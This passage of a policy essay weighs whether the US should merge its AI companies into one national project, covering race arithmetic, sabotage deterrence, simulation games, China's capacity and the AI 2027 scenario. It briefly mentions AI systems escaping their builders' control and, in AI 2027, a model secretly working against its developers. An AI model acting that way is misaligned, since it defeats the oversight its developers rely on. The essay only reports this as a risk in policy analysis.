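| Rival needs six months to reorganise | Rival wins by 0.9 | Leader wins by 3.1 |
| Rival's speed-up is 1.2 | Leader wins by 0.3 | Leader wins by 4.3 |
| Rival's speed-up is 1.5 | Rival wins by 4 | Tie |
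| Leader needs eight months to reorganise | Rival wins by 2.8 | Rival wins by 0.1 |
| Leader has 10 months of work left, rival 13 | Leader wins by 1.2 | Leader wins by 0.5 |

Most of the fall in the lead comes from assuming that the rival can reorganise in half the time. But even if the rival's merger had the same figures as the leader's, a three-month lead would shrink to two months, because both sides would do the remaining work 1.5 times as fast.

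A rival that merges alone can't overtake if its speed-up is below 1.21, if the leader is more than 6.9 months ahead, or if the leader has less than about 14 months of work left. The leader might still merge to widen its lead, but if it has less than 12 months of work left, merging would delay it. A rival that makes most of its progress by copying may not reach a speed-up of 1.21, since merging mainly speeds up its own research.

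Each month the rival waits before matching the leader's merger delays its finish by about 0.3 months, so if it waited more than about six months, the leader would finish at least three months ahead. If the rival merged first, the leader could wait about 3.6 months to begin its own merger and still win. Fear of a foreign merger is therefore a weaker reason to merge first if a government expects to notice one quickly and can respond.

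### The claim that racing defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. The case for racing assumes that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and describe three dangers that follow.

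- *War.* A superintelligence that could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent would threaten that rival's survival. The rival would have good reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded.
- *Loss of control.* An AI able to overpower other countries' armed forces could also overpower the state that built it. A decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the system.
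- *Concentrated power.* The few people in charge of the AI could dominate their own country. The United States might beat an authoritarian rival and lose its own democracy.

If rivals can steal the leading state's research, they keep up and the leader gains little by racing. If secrecy prevents this, they have more reason to attack. A rival that expected to win might not attack, but the race would then be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. A lead long enough to allow a pause may also frighten a rival into attacking, which is a serious difficulty for the argument that centralising helps by giving the leader a larger lead.

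Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do so. Even far from perfect inspections could therefore prevent a race. The 11 per cent threshold depends on the assumption that mutual restraint is worth five times as much as racing alone.

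Another example shows how a race could start anyway. Suppose the United States puts the risk of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10 per cent. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome just as bad as losing control. The United States will then choose to build, despite knowing the danger.

Satellites could spot the huge data centres that a superintelligence project would need. Katzke and Futerman accept that monitoring would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Monitoring may already be harder than they suggest, because American companies use their compute for both research and serving customers. A state project with its own data centres might be easier to monitor than several companies, so a merger could make an agreement both more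 urgent and easier to verify.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that a trust dilemma is only one possibility. In their model, each of two states either pauses, which makes its AI safe, or races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the states are nearly level and don't consider a catastrophe bad enough to deter them, racing is the only stable outcome. If they consider it much worse than losing the race, both pause. In between, they either face a trust dilemma, in which it is stable for both to race or for both to pause, or the leader pauses while the follower races in the hope of overtaking.

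The disagreement is therefore largely about what governments believe. Roussel and colleagues think that concern about AI is growing, which would make a joint pause more likely, but they see limited room for one now. Much of their evidence comes from experts' statements and public opinion polls, which may not match the views of the people who would decide.

The assumption that the leader would gain a decisive advantage could also be wrong. If AI improves military power gradually, a country that comes second can still keep up. It would have less reason to attack the leader, and the leader would have less reason to race.

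### Whether the threat of sabotage would stop a race

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance before it succeeded. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. If they are right, an American Manhattan Project for AI would provoke an attack and fail to win the race.

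Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotage is feasible because the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. They also say that most laboratories have weak security and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A state could prepare for such attacks, but that would take time and money away from research.

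In the example where only the leader merges, sabotage that stopped its project for four months would cancel the time saved by merging, and a seven-month stoppage would cancel its whole lead. A merger might also make sabotage easier. Katzke and Futerman warn that an extremely centralised project is more vulnerable to a single military attack. That vulnerability depends on how the government carries out the merger, since the chips could stay in data centres across the country. If those data centres shared software, a cyberattack could still reach all of them.

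Critics doubt that the threat of attack would deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state loses its project even if it stops to avoid an attack, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats could still steer the state away from the most dangerous methods. They particularly want to deter fully autonomous AI research.

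AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that it may also be hard to know when to attack. Even the US government learned late of Anthropic's Mythos model, and a foreign government would probably have found out later. A state that misjudged its rival's progress could attack too early or too late. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks autonomous research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections for this process range from months to years. They also argue that threats can work without an exact threshold, since the United States has never specified which cyberattacks would lead it to use nuclear weapons.

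In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney have also questioned whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when the two are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that autonomous research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

Nobody has tested these arguments. States can clearly damage data centres, but that doesn't show that threatening to do so would make a rival stop. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the proposed regime as one in which countries limit their own AI development while using threats to make rivals do the same. A government that had just merged its companies to win the race could hardly make a credible demand that its rivals hold back.

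*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. Rivals would then have less to gain from sabotage, and the United States would have less reason to panic about it. The strategy seems to favour several projects in different places over one that a single attack could stop.

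### What players did in simulated races

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually formed four teams, representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams chose policies and decided what AI research to pursue, sometimes in secret. A facilitator decided what happened next, often with the help of dice.

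Stealing models or research secrets was among the most common actions. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from completing its most advanced AI. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for compute led China to seize Taiwan's chip factories, which slowed Western companies but did not stop them.

Governments often tried to nationalise companies or partner with them towards the end of the game. Full nationalisation was more common in China, where the players representing the state and the company tended to act as one team. Some teams agreed to slow down or develop AI together, but at least one team usually broke the agreement.

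The games also give reason to doubt that a leader would use its lead to be careful. Some players agreed to pause at an earlier stage, but no team delayed releasing its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns. Facilitators offered this choice in almost every game.

These results are better evidence of what could happen than of how likely it is. The same three people helped to design the game, ran the sessions and wrote the study, and only 17 of the 43 games had completed record forms. Most players came from Europe and North America, so the behaviour of "China" largely reflected Western ideas about the country. The rules also added obstacles to American nationalisation, such as opposition in Congress, which partly explains why nationalisation was easier in China. Each turn represented two years, too long to show whether a merger that took a few months would change who won.

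### Whether China could merge its companies faster

China could probably order a merger faster than the United States could, but it is less clear that it could get the merged project working faster. The Communist Party doesn't have to fear a revolt like Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, according to infoLibre's *China convierte la inteligencia artificial en bandera ideológica*. In 2021 the party made some large technology companies split up their activities and barred others from listing on the stock market. So it can reorganise powerful companies, but breaking up a business is different from making competing researchers work together.

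President Xi Jinping has described China's ability to concentrate resources on major projects as a national advantage, enikos.gr reports. China has some of the means to do this. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes a National Integrated Computing Network meant to pool computing resources from public and private data centres. State-owned companies have also formed an AI consortium with private firms, universities and research institutes, according to Liberal.gr's *Κίνα*. Its priorities are industrial uses, data and finance, and do not include building a single leading model.

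Other evidence suggests that a merger would be difficult. RAND found that China's existing policy allocated AI chips to companies inefficiently, and a merged project would depend on the state to allocate them well. Local governments in cities such as Shanghai and Shenzhen have set up their own state-backed laboratories, which might resist losing staff and money to a national project. State ownership would not guarantee cooperation, as the Soviet Moon programme showed.

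Three months may therefore be too short an estimate for China's reorganisation in the example. China's legal advantages would mostly shorten the wait before a merger, not the work of combining software and research plans afterwards. If China took as long to reorganise as the United States, the American lead in the example would stay at about three months.

The speed-up China could get from centralising is also uncertain. American export controls limit how many advanced chips China has, but the gain from pooling them depends on how they are currently divided. If the leading Chinese laboratory has only a small share of them, a merger could give it several times as much compute, though the total would still be small by American standards.

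China's government may also be less interested in this race than the US government assumes. According to RAND, Chinese leaders talk less about reaching AGI than about using AI in industry. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that shortages and government policy have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. Some Chinese companies do want AGI, however. In June 2026, Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reported that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of all its departments to pursue AGI, and that Zhipu planned to fund its own effort with money from a stock market listing. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion in investment.

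There is no public sign that American policy has led China to merge these companies. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes competition between them as brutal, and in September *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) still called the Chinese system "managed pluralism". China's main AI programmes also began too early to be a response to recent American measures. China published its national AI plan in 2017, and the computing network was under construction by June 2025, five months before Trump launched the Genesis Mission.

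But the United States has not merged its companies either, so China has had no merger to match. The Super Intelligence Force was only two months old in early December 2026, so any Chinese response to it might not be visible yet. China's reaction to export controls is easier to see. RAND reports that Chinese companies have had to choose between improving their models now and making themselves less vulnerable to sanctions. But this may be a poor guide to how China would respond to an American merger.

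## Centralising early, late or only in an emergency

The earlier a government merges its AI companies, the longer it has to make up the time lost to reorganising them. But governments rarely act on a danger that experts still dispute, so some forecasters expect a merger only when very advanced AI is plainly near. A government could also plan a merger but carry it out only if a rival threatens its lead. Some people oppose merging the companies at any time, while others might welcome a merger because it could slow AI development.

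### Early, while a delay costs little

A six-month reorganisation can ruin a project with six months of work left, but a project with three years left can recover. The risk of theft is another reason to start early. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports on a 12-month investigation by Gladstone AI, a company that studies the national security risks of AI. Harris and Harris interviewed over 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators, and concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Researchers told them that a single algorithmic idea that takes ten minutes to explain can make training ten times as efficient. A merger that sped up American research without stopping such leaks would speed up Chinese research too.

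Sabotage could lose a project even more time than theft. A former special forces operator estimated that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component of a large data centre, and the site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. Better defences can take years to build, because many components come from China or have waiting lists of several years. Most of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and many details are blacked out in the published version, so outsiders can't check it.

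Harris and Harris also doubt that political support would arrive in time. They think Congress would probably fund a national project only after AI had shown abilities that obviously resembled weapons of mass destruction, and by then it would be too late to build the project securely.

Harris and Harris want the government to secure the existing laboratories immediately, whether or not it ever starts a national project, and to delay China's progress. They think research towards superintelligence should advance only once it is secure. Despite the title of their report, they do not call for an early merger, and they leave open whether the government should nationalise the laboratories, hire them as contractors or just offer them incentives. They also accept that security measures can slow development, and say that falling behind because of burdensome rules would be as bad as falling behind because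 of theft.

An early merger has a different weakness. Its main benefit fades, because pooling gives the project extra compute only once, while companies keep buying more every year. Suppose the leading laboratory's compute would quadruple each year without a merger. A merged project starts with 2.5 times as much, but it depends on public budgets and only triples its compute each year. After about 38 months, the laboratory would have had as much compute without the merger. If the project only doubled its compute each year, this would happen after 16 months.

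A merger three years before the end of the race could leave a country with fewer chips in the final year than it would have had without one. An early merger also forces the government to choose a leader before it knows which laboratory will turn out best. The best date leaves enough time to recover from the reorganisation, but not so much that slower growth cancels the gain from merging.

### Late, once the stakes are obvious

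A government that waits learns whether advanced AI is near, which company leads and how close its rival is. Meanwhile, private investors pay for the data centres. Support for centralising that would otherwise take years to build can also come quickly in a crisis, and companies may be less willing to fight a merger in court when the danger is obvious.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project* (2024) that the US government would suddenly centralise AI development once AI seemed threatening enough. He compared this to the response to COVID-19. In early March 2020 many officials still dismissed the virus, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars in spending.

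The government could centralise AI development without ordinary nationalisation. The leading laboratories might merge more or less voluntarily in a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, which would deal with them much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing. The government would still direct the single resulting project.

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, as officials asked whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. This has partly happened. A commission advising Congress recommended such a project in 2024, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February 2026, and Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force that October.

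Aschenbrenner expected the project itself to be under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred researchers moving to a secure location and Congress providing trillions of dollars for chips and power. By December 2026 there was no public sign of either the move or the funding. The six companies that signed the White House accord were still competitors, and private companies were paying for most of the computing. The government had become much more involved in AI but had not taken over the research. The forecast had not failed, because the period it covered had only just begun.

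Aschenbrenner expected the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted". But if a project was inevitable, an earlier start seemed better to him, because officials would need a couple of years to improve security, learn about the technology and build a merged laboratory that worked.

His own timeline shows how much the start date matters. He expected superintelligence by 2030. If the companies would reach it at the start of 2030 without a merger, a project started in December 2026 would have 37 months. That is just enough to break even after an 18-month reorganisation at half speed, assuming the merged project then works 1.5 times as fast as before. A project started at the end of 2028 would have only a year, just enough to break even after a six-month reorganisation on the same assumptions.

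### In reserve, in case the lead is threatened

A government could also leave its companies alone while they are winning and prepare to merge them if that changes. It would keep the benefits of competition and reorganise only if it needed to. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, the American government takes this approach to its companies, including the leading one, OpenBrain. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, but the decisions in it are still its authors' assumptions.

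| Date in the story | Decision | Situation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2026 | China begins to merge its AI researchers into one project | China is about six months behind, with 12% of the world's AI compute |
| February 2027 | The US president declines to nationalise OpenBrain but adds security requirements | China steals OpenBrain's latest model soon afterwards |
| August 2027 | The White House plans to give OpenBrain its American rivals' data centres if the lead is threatened | China is two months behind |
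| October 2027 | Government officials join a committee that oversees OpenBrain | The committee must decide whether to slow down |
| November 2027, slower ending only | The president carries out the data-centre plan | The American lead is disappearing |

China's merger happens in stages over about a year. According to the scenario's footnotes, the companies at first share only ideas and mostly finish work already under way. By the end of 2026 they are sharing models and dividing tasks among their data centres, so one site might train a new model while another runs experiments. Merging in stages could plausibly limit the delay, because no company has to interrupt a large training run to begin.

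In AI 2027, China's lag shrinks from six months to two, but this is not an estimate of the merger's effect, because China also steals an American model and uses it to speed up its own research. In August 2027 it is still working at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute.

In February 2027, advisers present the US president with options ranging from no change to full nationalisation. Technology executives among them warn that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". The president accepts this and only tightens OpenBrain's security, too late to prevent the theft. The executives have an obvious interest in keeping their companies independent, but the arithmetic partly supports their argument, because a front-runner with a secure lead could lose more from a bad merger than it could gain from a good one.

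The August plan relies on the Defense Production Act. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that carrying it out would be a political and legal nightmare if the companies' CEOs resisted, though the government might win them over by giving them a role.

### How the scenario uses its emergency plan

In the slower ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes six to four to slow down after finding signs that OpenBrain's best AI is working against its developers. The company spends October training a safer but less capable model, and China catches up. The president then shuts down the advanced AI projects of five trailing American companies and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain. The merger is meant to protect the lead while the company works more carefully.

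In Kokotajlo and colleagues' story, the companies' leaders have doubts about OpenBrain's safety record and receive places in the new project. They cooperate, accepting token payments for their chips and not suing. American organisations own about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, but the government leaves out 20 of those 70 percentage points because that compute is in small clusters, supports critical services or is otherwise too difficult to gather and secure.

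Even after the merger, the two countries have AI systems of similar ability by December, but OpenBrain has five times as much compute and slowly pulls ahead. By February 2028 its AI speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for China's. Superintelligence arrives in April, four months later than in the ending where the race continues.

In the scenario, the merger causes a leadership struggle but no clear reorganisation delay. This is more plausible because AI systems already do nearly all the research, so losing staff matters less. Even so, the merger has only five months to speed up research before superintelligence arrives. If the extra compute made research 1.58 times as fast, but the reorganisation first halved OpenBrain's speed for more than about 2.7 months, superintelligence would arrive later than without the merger.

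The authors say neither ending is a recommendation. The slower one is useful mainly because it shows that an emergency merger would need willing company leaders, quick transfers and AI that can do most of the research to work.

### Why an emergency is a bad time to reorganise

A government has the clearest reason to merge its AI companies when their lead is threatened, but that is also when it has the least time to do it. Suppose a rival begins to work 1.5 times as fast as the leader, so the lead shrinks by half a month every month. The government takes two months to confirm this and order a merger, and the lead shrinks by one month in that time. The reorganisation then halves the leader's speed for six months, during which the lead shrinks by a full month every month, bringing the total loss to seven months.

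The leader would therefore have needed a seven-month lead when the trouble began just to avoid falling behind. The June 2026 estimate of the gap with China was only three to six months. After the reorganisation, a merged project working 1.5 times as fast as before would only match the rival's pace, so it would not rebuild its lead.

An emergency might shorten the delay. Employees could be more willing to accept new managers, and judges might hesitate to suspend the merger. But a frightened government could make mistakes that slow the work further, such as locking out foreign researchers before it has checked them. A reserve plan should therefore come into force when the lead starts to shrink, not when the rival has nearly caught up. Acting this early would cause more false alarms, because estimates of the gap are uncertain by several months.

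### Leaving the companies separate

Opponents of a merger can point out that the United States took the lead with competing private companies. A government can also use a company's AI without owning the company, so a contract may be enough if it wants better cyber defences or intelligence analysis. In April 2026 the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, although the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

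Owning a lab might not give the state what it wanted. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard raises the problem of tacit knowledge, the skills and judgement that people have but have not written down. The state can seize computers and model files, but not an engineer's sense of which experiment to try next. jhallard treats the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an opening move rather than an isolated contract quarrel, so the question may come up again.

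Specialists who take the security problem seriously share some of these doubts. Most of the energy, defence and national security specialists whom Harris and Harris consulted, including some government officials, did not expect the government to run an AI project well from day to day. Harris and Harris would limit the government to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, control of the AI and the chain of command, and leave the research to the companies' experts.

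The strongest objection to leaving the companies alone is that they may be unable to protect themselves. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably could not withstand China's full effort to steal its models. But this is a better argument for government protection than for merging the companies. Harris and Harris want the National Security Agency to work directly with every leading laboratory and the government to share intelligence about threats. Both are possible while the companies still compete.

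The state could also take control gradually without merging anything. It might begin with a defence contract, then require background checks, place security staff in a company and demand a say in major decisions. In *AI 2027*, the government does all of this to OpenBrain before it takes the other companies' chips. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but backs down after staff protest.

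Each step causes less disruption than a merger would, and the government can stop if the results are bad. But gradual control could bring some of a merger's drawbacks without its extra compute. If security rules slowed the leading laboratory by 10 per cent with 24 months of work left, it would finish 2.7 months later, with no speed-up from pooling to offset the delay. The rules could still be worthwhile if they prevented a theft that would have wiped out the lead.

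Gradual control may also make a later merger more likely, because the remaining steps are easier once the government has vetted a company's staff and joined its management. People who support partial control as an alternative to a merger could therefore help prepare for one.

### Merging in order to slow down

Some readers of Hadshar and Davidson's analysis expected a merger to slow research, and one author tentatively agreed. That delay would be a benefit to anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast, and someone who wanted more time for safety research could favour a merger because of it.

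A single project could also slow down on purpose more easily. Aschenbrenner notes that Western laboratories might want to use part of their lead to work on safety, but would have to coordinate to do so. If one company paused alone, its domestic competitors could overtake it. The head of a merged project could pause all the country's leading research with one decision.

But a reorganisation is a poor way to gain time. It would plausibly delay progress by nine months at most, and the pooled compute could later make up for that. Time lost to bad management would not go towards safety, and a foreign rival would keep working. The power to pause matters more than the delay, but the government could also use that power to speed up.

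The slower ending of *AI 2027* illustrates this risk. The government approves a careful approach in October 2027 and pools the companies' compute to support it. By February 2028 the project has regained its lead, and its AI gives the president options that include racing and making a deal with China. After consulting the committee, the president chooses to race, and the centralisation that supported caution now gives the project an advantage.

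AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, later proposed a different way to slow down. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends Plan A, in which the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. That ten-year delay is more than 13 times the longest plausible delay from a merger. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a verified slowdown involving "multiple companies across multiple countries". Plan A does not rely on a single national project.

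Plan A would give people time to make AI safe while avoiding an unprecedented concentration of power in a few hands, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team. Keeping several companies also serves the second of these aims, which a merger would work against.

A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the plan underestimated politics, because a presidential candidate might promise to take over AI companies if voters feared AI and disliked the companies. The reader also doubted that a country could make a deal with China and keep its AI companies privately owned, since a government that thought superintelligence was dangerous enough to need such a deal would not leave it to private companies.

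That objection may be right about the political pressure, but private ownership doesn't rule out a treaty. International inspectors already visit privately owned chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Trust is a more serious obstacle. By April 2025, Harris and Harris had not spoken to any national security professional who took cooperation with China on superintelligence seriously. They thought a deal would need technology that let each side check the other's chips, and that this was years away. If no deal is possible, a merger might be the only way for a government to slow all its own companies together, but its country would be slowing down alone.

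### Preparing without merging

A government that isn't ready to merge its companies could still prepare to make a later merger faster. In the emergency example, the leader loses seven months of its lead. If preparation cut the decision from two months to one and the reorganisation from six months to two, the leader would lose only 2.5 months.

Background checks are an obvious place to start. Harris and Harris were told that the process for Top Secret clearances is too slow and misses useful information. A senior researcher at one leading laboratory estimated that well over half its researchers were born abroad, so a rushed process could stop a lot of work. Harris and Harris suggest creating a faster system for AI staff and greatly expanding a programme that already helps US national laboratories hire foreign experts. Some people would fail or refuse the checks, but starting early would give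 their employers time to replace them.

Standby contracts could settle disputes that would otherwise begin on the day of the merger. They could set a price for compute, name the project's leaders and specify which staff keep access to which systems. They could also protect investors. Harris and Harris suggest giving the original investors a share of the profits from any models the project can safely sell, perhaps based on the companies' market values when they merge. Without such an agreement, investors might cut spending as soon as they thought a merger was likely. But the government would have to update the contracts often, because a company that deserved to lead the project one year might have fallen behind by the next.

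Compatible software would shorten the technical work. Engineers could agree on common data formats in advance and test whether one company's training code runs on another's chips. In *AI 2027*, China's mixture of chips makes its training code slow and prone to failure, and engineers need a month or two to fix most of the problems, even with help from a stolen AI model. Companies might resist this early work because it would take engineers away from their own products and could reveal trade secrets to competitors.

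Secure buildings take longest, so a government that left them until an emergency would have to improve the security of existing data centres while they were running. Harris and Harris recommend starting with small prototypes, such as a single AI chip or a group of eight, and having experts attack them. Engineers could then fix the weaknesses before building anything larger. They might also learn which security measures slow research most.

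Preparation would make the merger faster, but a rival could notice the preparations. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that the United States could not hide a superintelligence project, because of the energy it would use. They expected China to respond by speeding up its own projects and disrupting the American one. Intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that spreading the project across several states would not solve the problem, because the links between sites would be too vulnerable. Kokotajlo and colleagues are more optimistic. Their fictional company connects data centres across the country with fibre-optic cables, although they acknowledge some risk of eavesdropping.

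China may already react to American plans that involve no merger. Harris and Harris note that it announced one trillion yuan of AI investment, which they value at about $275 billion after adjusting for prices, within days of the announcement of OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. The timing is weak evidence of a reaction, because a government could hardly plan so large an investment in a few days.

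Even quiet preparations would give a rival some reason to worry. In the earlier example where both countries merge their companies, the American lead falls to 1.2 months, but it would be 3.9 months if the United States could reorganise in two months instead of six. China would also have less time to respond after noticing that a merger had begun, so it might merge its own companies first or prepare to do so.

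Some preparations look more threatening than others. Background checks, stronger data centres and compatible software are useful even if the companies never merge, so a government can adopt them for other reasons. A standby contract to combine the companies is useful only for a merger. It would shorten the legal disputes, but if it leaked, it would be the clearest evidence that the government was preparing to race.
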